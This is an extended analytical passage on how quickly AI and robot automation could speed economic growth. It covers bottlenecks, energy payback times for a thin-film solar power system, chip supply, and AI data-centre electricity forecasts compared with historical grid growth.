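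### When one input holds back the rest

Lee's last few per cent are an example of what *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, inputs combine only in fixed proportions, such as one engine per car body. If σ is one, more of one input can always make up for less of another, but each further reduction takes a larger increase to offset. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

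If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automating tasks worth a third of GDP, or roughly half of what labour is now paid, raises output by less than a fifth. If machines could do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people always had to do the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%, which the paper assumes is 0.5% a year.

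Jones and Tonetti also simulate the whole process, including the automation of research. If automation continues as it has across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, a doubling time of 28 years. If every industry improves as fast as computer manufacturing has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when the economy doubles about every seven years. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

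The figures rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic. In their baseline, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

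Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they would last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was limiting output. The model also lacks digital workers, whose number could grow through investment. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that if AI and robots can do everything people can, human labour no longer limits any task, so any remaining bottleneck shows that such AI has not arrived. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. A model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation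 is fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations are partly consistent with this, since growth also explodes in them when machines can do every task. They and Binder therefore disagree less about a fully automated economy than about whether and when one will exist. Growth well above 10% before 2040 would exceed even their fast simulation and count strongly against the slow case. Slower growth would be less conclusive, because in the simulation based on ordinary business, the paths with and without permanent weak links look the same for the next 75 years.

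The same logic applies to a metal or a fuel, and there full automation does not remove the problem. Suppose that an input accounts for 5% of costs and that its supply grows 5% a year. Everything else is machinery, which the economy builds from its own output and which would double every year if nothing were scarce. With *K* for machinery and *R* for the scarce input, both starting at 1, output is

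Y = (0.95 K^ρ + 0.05 R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

and *K* grows by 0.693 *Y* a year. If the input can't be replaced at all (σ = 0), output is simply the smaller of *K* and *R*. If σ = 1, it is K^0.95 × R^0.05.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after ten years (start = 1) | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 1.6 | 14 years |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 23 | 7 years |
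| 1 | 310 | 1.4 years |
| No scarce input | 1,024 | 1 year |

An input that costs almost nothing today can thus limit the growth of the whole economy. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, substituting other inputs for the scarce one gives a one-off gain of about 3.6 times, and then growth falls back to that of the scarce input. If the elasticity is one, the shortage slows growth only slightly for a long time before the effect becomes serious.

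Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, assume an elasticity of substitution of one for natural resources. They agree that an irreplaceable fixed input would eventually stop growth even under full automation, but they think such a limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. With a fixed resource share of 5%, their formula gives long-run growth of twenty times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year would sustain growth of 20% a year, doubling output about every three and a half years.

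These reasons to doubt a permanent limit apply less to the first ten years. Resources are cheap in an economy that grows 3% a year, but that is poor evidence of how easily industry could do without them if everything else doubled annually. Replacing a material usually means redesigning products and plants, and fast growth leaves little time for that. The slow case can be tested when an input becomes scarce. If its price rises several-fold and the industries that use it keep expanding much faster than its supply, the elasticity of substitution must be higher than the slow case assumes.

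### Permits, rules and slow organisations

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, however quickly laboratory research advances. They base this on how earlier technologies spread. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had still made little difference to measured productivity, because factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed their hiring and training to match. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how many cars developers could put on real roads to gather experience. In risky uses, regulation often enforces such limits.

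A follow-up in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, *AGI is not a milestone*, is more relevant to factories and power plants. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor write that present laws, norms and institutions already hold back simple kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure, and that growth averaged below 3% a year even in the Industrial Revolution. In a later essay about AI risks, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they describe an American government weakened by decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. Neither essay examines permits for mines or factories in detail, so it is a large step from these general remarks to a growth rate.

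Cunningham uses a calculation to argue against the claim that slow diffusion would keep growth slow. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, a rate at which half of a fixed gap would take twenty years to close. After five years, potential output has grown 32-fold and actual output has more than doubled. From then on, actual output grows nearly as fast as potential output, about four and a half years behind it.

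That reply is less convincing for robots than for software. Cunningham lets potential output double regardless of how much the economy really produces. In a robot economy, potential output depends on machines that someone has already built, and only actual output can go into building them. At a steady growth rate *r*, actual output is a fraction a / (a + r) of potential output, where *a* is the speed at which the gap closes, 0.035 a year in the example. The growth rate then has to satisfy

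r = 0.693 × a / (a + r)

which gives 0.139, or one doubling every five years instead of every year. If half the gap closed in five years, the doubling time would be 2.8 years. Slow adoption could thus produce the long doubling times that sceptics expect, provided that it slows the robot industries themselves as well as their customers.

Permits can delay growth or limit its rate. If an office takes three years to process each application but can handle any number at once, companies can apply early, and the wait mainly delays the start. If the office can handle only 5% more applications each year, approvals become the irreplaceable input in the first row of the table above. Local opposition would also limit the rate of growth wherever companies must win over a different town for each new plant.

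The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace. It notes that doctors and lawyers took up chatbots long before their institutions had approved any, and it expects AI to help officials cut red tape. It concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where it has to build robots and refit factories. A zone with permissive rules could still matter a great deal. If it held 1% of the world's industry and doubled every year while the rest stood still, it would match the rest in under seven years. But it would need ore from mines that other governments control.

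In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree with three people who wrote AI 2027 that things would not be normal if AI able to do virtually everything people do were developed and deployed within a decade. They therefore do not claim that growth would stay slow after the events of that scenario. Those events would show their own view to be wrong, because they expect such AI to need long experience in the real world, which laboratories cannot speed up. If the number of large plants approved doubled year after year, that would be evidence against the argument about permits in particular.

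### Too few chips or too few buyers

Even with enough permits and metal, a shortage of chips for robots could slow growth. In a comment on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that advanced semiconductors might be the hardest part of the capital stock to double every year, though this would probably not prevent a fast industrial explosion. Binder answered that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, even if they cost far more than he assumes, and that companies can make up for long lead times by building more plants at once. The reader was not fully persuaded, because extra money may not speed up a very complex industry, and chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling if not at the first. Another comment distinguished the most advanced chips, whose lithography machines are hard to produce in larger numbers, from older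 kinds that more factories could make.

Low cost does not rule out a chip shortage, and Binder conceded that one might not show up in his tables because chips are part of a larger sector. His assumptions allow a rough check, since they imply that an eight-chip server can run about 30 robots around the clock, or nearly four per chip. At that rate, the 2.2 billion machines that the reference case builds by the end of 2035 would need about 590 million chips. Cunningham expects the equivalent of roughly 100 million such chips in 2030 and considers yearly doubling after that a conservative extrapolation, which would give 3.2 billion by 2035. That is enough for the robots, with plenty left for office work. If each robot needed ten times as much computing, the robots alone would require 5.9 billion chips, more than the projected supply.

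Cotra already sees chip manufacturing as a constraint, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. She thinks this gives companies a reason to automate chip plants, while Lee suspects the shortage is of expertise that is hard to write down or move abroad. If advanced chip output doubled each year for several years, through new plants as well as better designs, that would be evidence against chip manufacturing being a constraint.

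Another reader of Binder's first part asked how the economy could grow faster than people's wish for more, as long as people remain in control. Companies make things because somebody eventually wants them, the reader argued, and nobody needs a new car every other day. One reply compared the robot economy to automated factories on an alien planet, which can expand whether or not the local animals want the products. The reader answered that this assumes humans have lost control. A further reply pointed to arms races and to rulers who want to remake the world, whose demand has no obvious limit. The reader considered these special cases. Someone else asked whether people could afford the output if robots pushed down wages while the boom raised the prices of energy and raw materials.

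In a peaceful economy under human control, private investors would not keep putting most output into new capital unless they expected someone to buy the final goods. But a gradual loss of interest in consumption isn't enough to stop growth. Trammell and Korinek show that when machines keep getting better at building machines, saving does not fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth as long as the value of extra consumption declines at a bounded rate. To prevent that acceleration, the value would have to decline ever more steeply as people grew richer, until they wanted almost nothing more.

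People might also keep wanting more but spend mainly on services, care or entertainment. GDP could then keep rising while demand for robots and steel levelled off, so final demand would limit the use of materials but not growth. The military build-up in the race ending of AI 2027 does not depend on consumer demand. Outside such a race, a sign that demand was not limiting industrial growth would be investment taking a growing share of output for years while the new factories' products still sold.

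## The case that doubling times could fall to weeks

The estimates of one doubling a year assume that robots take over roughly the machines and processes industry already has. Binder doubts this would stay true for long. He expects AI minds to outnumber human ones so heavily within a few doublings that their inventions would transform production again. Doubling times might then shrink to months and eventually to weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a case for weekly doubling.

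Some arguments for doubling times of weeks extrapolate from falling costs or point to organisms that reproduce quickly. Binder instead calculates how soon a power system could produce the energy needed to build a copy of itself.

### Falling costs and fast-breeding organisms

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how the cost of a product falls as producers make more of it. If robots become half as costly to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, and the growth rate of robots doubles. They found no reliable curve for robots, so they used curves from other industries. Production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware industries, 2 to 10 times in energy industries, and about three times in the economy as a whole. They conclude that the growth rate of robots would probably double after every one to five doublings in their number.

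Suppose the number of robots doubles in the first year, and the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots has doubled three times. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. After 5.8 years, the doubling time is eleven days and there are 33,000 times as many robots as at the start. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, the doubling time takes almost ten years to fall to eleven days, and by then there are 34 million times as many robots.

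This arithmetic would eventually bring the doubling time to zero, so Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. Some bacteria double their numbers in hours but are probably too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore put the fastest possible doubling time at days or weeks. AI 2027 also cites plants and insects that double within weeks, and bacteria that double in hours.

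An appendix to *The industrial explosion* checks whether the number of robots would reach a physical limit before doubling times fell to weeks. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered humanoids that drew 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as companies had built by 2025. Extrapolated that far, the cautious experience curve gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours, and the fastest less than a second. No factory could work that fast, so we can learn little from extrapolating an experience curve over a billionfold increase.

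Davidson and Hadshar add that some other type of capital might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. Energy is an obvious candidate. In this calculation, humanoid robots start from almost nothing and can double thirty times, whereas world power use could double only about eight times before solar panels covered all the land. At the rates seen in energy industries, energy costs could halve between one and four times over those eight doublings.

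Some readers thought the estimate of growth was too slow, and others thought it was too fast. One argued that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, so machines could at least match fruit flies and might beat them. Another expected superintelligent engineers to learn more from each doubling of production than people do, but neither reader gave a figure. Among those who thought the estimate too fast, one disputed the claim that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, arguing that for most of history human populations grew until land and food ran short. Another expected energy and raw material prices to soar once robot factories needed large amounts of both.

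### Energy payback as a speed limit

One commenter pointed out that a factory that runs on solar panels has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its daughter factory, which takes a long time with existing panels. Another replied that no physical law requires it to take a year, since plants such as duckweed double within days. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how far engineers could shorten that time.

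Energy payback time is the time an energy system must run to produce the energy that was spent on building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if the owners put all of its output into making more panels, and everything else were free, the number of panels could grow by only a tenth of itself each day. In general, for a payback time *P*,

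g ≤ 1 / P

and the doubling time is at least 0.693 *P*. In this example, it can't be shorter than seven days.

Other industries have payback times too. A steel industry, for example, needs steel for its own mills, for the machines in them and for the suppliers of both. Binder calculated these times from the 2017 American tables, assuming that robots replace workers, plants run at emergency utilisation, and nobody builds offices or driver's cabs. The second column is for an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms like today's.

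| Sector | Payback with present technology (years) | Payback when electrified with solar (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.082 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

The payback time for electric power looks very short today because it counts only the electricity used to build power plants, and much of the other energy used comes from oil and gas. Once everything runs on electricity, the payback time is longer. Electric power alone then limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the limit for the whole economy is 0.48. This raises the doubling time from about seven months to seventeen.

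### A power system built to last one year

A power system could recover the energy used to build it sooner if its materials took less energy to make. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy, called the Gibbs free energy, for turning ore or other raw materials into finished materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires more complex plants, which also take energy to build.

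Using less material offers much larger savings. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. That durability, like that of factory equipment, is of little use in an economy that doubles quickly, so Binder designed every component to last one year.

He first considered other power sources. At the limits set by physics, nuclear and fossil fuel plants would also take days or weeks to produce the energy needed to build them. But fossil fuels are finite and warm the climate, and nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

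The solar panel in his design is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about as much as office paper. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that half a micrometre is enough. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep water out.

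A square metre of solar film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts on average over day and night, if it converted 25% of the light to electricity and lost a fifth of that output to dust, heat and wiring. At that rate, it would generate the energy used to make the film alone in 28 hours.

Getting the power to users takes more energy and materials. Copper cables collect the current, and a converter on each hectare raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. A 1,000 km line needs about 3 kg of aluminium for the conductor and 13 kg of steel for the towers for each kilowatt it carries. Such a line accounts for about half of the energy used to build the whole system.

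The design uses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust. The ore is almost free, but the batteries return only about 55% of the electricity they take in. Lithium-ion batteries return 85–90% but need roughly ten times as much material per unit of energy stored.

The table gives the payback time in days. The last column assumes that making each material takes only the thermodynamic minimum energy, which no real plant would achieve.

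| Distance to users | No storage | With storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Storage shortens the payback time when power is sent over long distances. Without storage, the line has to carry the full midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much conductor.

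A reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the four hours of battery storage in its solar scenario were far too little for reliable power. Binder agreed and referred to the fourth part, whose energy figures imply about twelve hours of storage, enough for a night but not for several days of cloud. Storing a week's output would lengthen the payback time at 1,000 km from 10 days to about 36. Factories could avoid this by slowing down in bad weather.

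### Adding factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling time of about seven days, but that payback time leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the film, cables and batteries. This energy hardly matters in an ordinary economy, because a factory spreads it over decades of production. It matters much more when the economy doubles every two weeks, because the average factory is then less than three weeks old.

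An aluminium smelter shows how large the effect is. One smelting cell makes about 810 tonnes a year, and producing that much metal takes 62 terajoules (TJ, a million MJ). Building the cell takes 2.6 TJ, as much as goes into 16 days of its production. If the average cell has been running for about 19 days, building cells adds almost 90% to the energy needed to make aluminium.

Binder repeated this calculation for 36 processes. Together they lengthen the payback time by an amount proportional to the growth rate, because faster growth means younger factories. With *g* as the growth rate per day, the limit for the 1,000 km system with storage is the solution of

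g × (10.4 + 154 g) = 1

This gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Smelting aluminium, making towers and making silicon power chips account for 60% of the figure of 154.

Delays raise the doubling time further, as construction lags do in the model of the whole economy. The average delay for the power system is about two and a half days, much of it for installation and waiting for sunrise. Binder estimates delays of two to three weeks for most factories and up to five weeks for aluminium cells and porcelain kilns, which have to heat up slowly so that their linings don't crack. With these delays, the doubling time is 16 days.

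The other versions of the design give times from 9 days, for power used on site without storage, to 23 days, for power sent 1,000 km without storage. Even if materials spent twelve days in transit at every step of the supply chain, the fastest possible doubling would take no more than about a month.

The construction times are very short by present standards. If every factory in the chain took 168 days to build, as Tesla's Shanghai plant did, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month. If each took a year, the doubling time would be about seven weeks. These results mainly show how much growth a limit based on energy alone would permit. To double every seven weeks with factories that take a year to build, an economy would need about 150 times as many factories under construction as in operation. It might have enough energy for that, but it would also need enough cranes, machine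 tools and robots.

### Materials for a much larger power system

The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts (TW, a thousand GW). Binder compared how much of each element his design needs at that scale and larger ones with the US Geological Survey's 2026 reserve estimates. At 6,000 TW, panels would cover all the land on Earth. Amounts are in millions of tonnes, and the last column gives the system size that would use up each reserve.

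| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 or less | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
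| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Binder rounds the first limits to about 100 TW for iodine and caesium and 1,000 TW (one petawatt, PW) for tin. Iodine can also be extracted from seawater at a higher cost. A caesium shortage is harder to solve with more mining, but only the perovskite layers contain caesium, and he thinks designs without it should be possible. He expects copper to become a problem only when panels cover most of the land. The table suggests this would happen earlier, since the design would use up copper reserves at 1,100 TW and all known copper resources at about 1,700 TW, both with less than half of the land covered.

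At one doubling every 16 days, growth would soon reach all of these limits. A system of 18 TW would exhaust the caesium and iodine reserves in about a month and reach 6,000 TW in four and a half months. Growth at this speed could therefore last only briefly. In the reference case, machines draw only 2.2 TW at the end of 2035, far below these quantities.

Mines could also fall behind demand long before deposits ran out. Going from 18 to 36 TW in 16 days would take about a million tonnes of copper a day, which is roughly what the world's mines produce in two weeks. Binder's energy calculation includes energy for mining and smelting, but it does not show that anyone could open mines fast enough.

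Another reader of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The solar film contains neither metal, but electronics use gold, so the objection applies more to robots and computers than to the power supply.

### Unproven parts

Several components have never worked at this scale or for this long. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, and Binder expects 22–25% from complete panels. It is still unclear whether such a thin film would survive a year of rain and sun. Past forecasts for thin-film solar cells are a reason for caution. Earlier projections had described thin films that were both cheap and highly efficient, but in 2018 Zhou and Carbajales-Dale found that these had not yet appeared because the cheap ones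 were still inefficient. They also found, however, that thin films had brought the best improvements in energy return, which supports Binder's choice.

A shorter film life would do little harm while growth lasted. If the film failed after three months, the pieces failing on any given day would have been made when the system was about a fiftieth of its current size, so replacing them would take little of the output. Once growth slowed, however, the owners would have to replace the entire film four times a year.

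The batteries need a catalyst that can last through a year of daily use, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder calls this the biggest open assumption about the storage. If the catalyst fails, the design could still work with a simpler one, but efficiency would fall from about 55% to about 50%, which would raise the cost.

The factory estimates are harder to check. Anthropic's model Claude helped develop the power system, worked out the lightest plant for each of the 36 processes, and estimated how long each would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important plants with the same industries in the 2017 tables. For the same output, most ranged from about the same weight as existing plants to six times lighter. Two were heavier, and the trucks were 19 times lighter because they would run around the clock. When he used the capital of today's factories throughout,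 the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32. The conclusion that a power system could double within a month or two therefore doesn't depend on Claude's plant designs, although it still depends on the film and the batteries.

### From power supply to the whole economy

The 16 days are a lower limit, because the calculation counts only the energy that goes into the power system and into the factories that build it. Including other requirements could only lengthen the doubling time, so the real economy could grow much more slowly.

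Binder's tables suggest that the omitted parts matter a great deal. If energy were free but other industries kept their present technology, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. A solar-powered economy would gain more from the new design, because it starts from 0.48 a year, but it could not exceed the same 1.5 without better technology elsewhere. Doubling in 16 days would require the rest of industry to grow at more than ten times that rate.

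Some readers of *The industrial explosion* thought that superintelligent AI would skip large machines. One proposed breeding small engineered organisms that could merge into bigger ones and build ordinary factories. Others expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive before robots had multiplied much. Binder leaves such technology out of his main calculation but points out that it would still need energy. Algae can double in a couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Nanomachines that stored power overnight and transmitted it across a country would face much the same constraints as the solar design and would still take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, Binder thinks energy alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

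Without nanotechnology, the hardest things to double may be vehicles, robots and computer chips. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that these more complex products plausibly would, because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Even the simple silicon chips in his power converters come from a plant that takes 151 days to process as much energy as went into building it, compared with 16 days for the aluminium cell. He does not estimate how fast the plants that make AI chips could reproduce, and says such products are harder to analyse from first principles than power or metal.

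## Electricity for AI data centres and the growth of US generation

A power system that doubles every 16 days is hypothetical. In the scenarios, the first large demand for new electricity comes from the data centres that train and run AI, before a robot economy exists, and ordinary power companies have to meet it. By late 2026, the early forecasts of that demand are old enough to compare with what companies have built.

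### How large the clusters were supposed to be

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, has the steepest projection. Aschenbrenner started from the cluster of chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which drew about 10 MW, and assumed that the largest cluster would keep growing tenfold every two years, or doubling in just over seven months. He allowed 1 kW, including cooling and networking, for each H100-equivalent (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The largest cluster would then need 100 GW in 2030. Running all year, it would use 876 TWh, or 20.6% of the 4,250 TWh he gives for yearly US electricity production, which agrees with his figure of "over 20%".

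A second table in the chapter gives the power for all AI worldwide as a share of US electricity production. The last column below adds Epoch AI's estimates for the largest real sites, which count only the computing hardware, not cooling.

| Year | Largest cluster, projected | All AI, projected share of US production | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 GW | 1–2% | |
| 2026 | 1 GW | 5% | 1.25 GW, running |
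| 2028 | 10 GW | 20% | 2.3 GW, under construction |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 100% | |

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, is more moderate. It projects that the leading company's computing power will grow from an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Nvidia's 2027 generation of chips is projected to do six times the work of an H100 for 3.3 times the power, or 550 W per H100-equivalent, compared with 680 W for the generation before it. At those rates, 15 million H100-equivalents would draw between 8 and 10 GW, and the 80 million projected worldwide in late 2027 would draw 44 to 54 GW. The chips need not all be in one place, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain's 2 GW in late 2025 is spread over a network of campuses across the United States.

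Efficiency explains much of the gap between the two projections. Aschenbrenner assumes a constant 1 kW per H100-equivalent until 2030, because he expects companies to use any saving for more computing. *The AI Power Surge*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), assumes that this falls from 1,400 W in 2024 to 249 W in 2030. At 249 W, the 100 million H100-equivalents in Aschenbrenner's 2030 cluster would need 25 GW. Projections from past trends are lower still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects 9 GW for the leading system in June 2030, and a report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, as summarised by Modern Power Systems, projects that a leading training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030.

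### The record by late 2026

Aschenbrenner was right about the size of the largest AI site in 2026. Epoch AI, which estimates power from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1,246 MW for its computing hardware. It has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, about 50% more than he projected. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW, and no other site has passed 1 GW.

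No single site looks able to reach the 10 GW projected for 2028. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The five largest planned sites total 9.1 GW, or 11 to 13 GW with cooling, so it would take all five to match the projected cluster.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Computing per watt improves by about 34% a year, so power at the largest site must have doubled roughly every nine months. From Colossus 2 to Fairwater, the doubling time would be 21 months. Part of that slowdown may be an artefact of the data, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has begun. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites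 go from empty land to operation in under two years. A company that broke ground now could therefore still open a bigger one before the end of 2028.

For AI as a whole, both projections for 2026 hold up well. The market research firm Gartner estimates that AI servers worldwide used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% at the sites Epoch AI tracks. Including them brings the 2026 total to nearly 230 TWh, an average draw of 26 GW. This equals 5% of US generation, as Aschenbrenner projected. Data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, which implies a total capacity of 32 to 43 GW. AI 2027's projection of 38 GW is in the middle of that range. Epoch AI counts only 20.4 GW across 99 sites, but it leaves out many smaller and older ones.

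Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, or about 335 TWh with overheads. Consumption would then have to grow much faster, to more than two and a half times that level in one year, to reach Aschenbrenner's projected 20% of US production in 2028.

### Forecasts of demand

CSIS's most aggressive scenario has the power demand of American generative AI growing from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, which would put it at 11 GW in 2026 if the growth rate were steady. Epoch AI's 99 sites, most of them in the United States, already have almost twice that capacity, so the scenario has been too cautious so far. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projects that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028. To reach 50 GW by the end of 2028, the tracked sites would have to grow to about two and a half times their current capacity, doubling every 19 months. They have recently grown faster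 than that, but delays could still keep them from reaching it. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two will open on time.

Other forecasts cover data centres of every kind, including those that store files or run websites. In 2024, the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would need 74 to 132 GW of capacity in 2028. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity that year, which is equivalent to an average power of half that capacity. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports a longer-range forecast by the energy research firm BloombergNEF, which derives demand from chips. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency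 expects data centres' global electricity consumption to roughly double between 2025 and 2030.

| Forecast | Covers | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | US generative AI | 4 GW (2024) | 84 GW (2030) | 1.4 years |
| Goldman Sachs | US data centres | 31 GW (2025) | 66 GW (2027) | 1.8 years |
| Lawrence Berkeley | US data centres | 40 GW (2024) | 74–132 GW (2028) | 2.3–4.5 years |
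| BloombergNEF, in Walton | US data centres | 118 GW (2030) | 207 GW (2033) | 3.7 years |
| IEA | World data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2030) | 5.2 years |

The IEA is the most cautious because it thinks shortages of chips, grid equipment and grid connections make faster growth before 2030 less likely. It expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple in five years, whereas Gartner expects consumption by AI servers to grow 2.7-fold in two. Although the two count slightly different things, the IEA's forecast for AI will have been far too low if Gartner's figure for 2027 proves correct.

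### How fast generation has grown

All these doubling times are short compared with the grid's. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden in which data-centre demand grows 19% a year and the grid grows 2%. At those rates, demand would double in four years and the grid in 35.

The grid grew much faster in the past. The table uses historical statistics from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and China's National Bureau of Statistics, with recent US figures from EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

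| Country and period | Generation, start to end (TWh) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1950–1960 | 334 to 759 | 8.6% | 8.4 years |
| US, 1960–1970 | 759 to 1,535 | 7.3% | 9.8 years |
| US, 1970–1980 | 1,535 to 2,290 | 4.1% | 17 years |
| US, 1980–1990 | 2,290 to 3,038 | 2.9% | 25 years |
| US, 1990–2000 | 3,038 to 3,802 | 2.3% | 31 years |
| US, 2000–2010 | 3,802 to 4,125 | 0.8% | 85 years |
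| US, 2010–2020 | 4,125 to 4,010 | −0.3% | none |
| US, 2020–2025 | 4,010 to 4,425 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| US, 2025–2026 | 4,425 to 4,539 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| China, 2000–2010 | 1,356 to 4,207 | 12.0% | 6.1 years |
| China, 2010–2020 | 4,207 to 7,779 | 6.3% | 11 years |
| China, 2020–2024 | 7,779 to 10,087 | 6.7% | 11 years |

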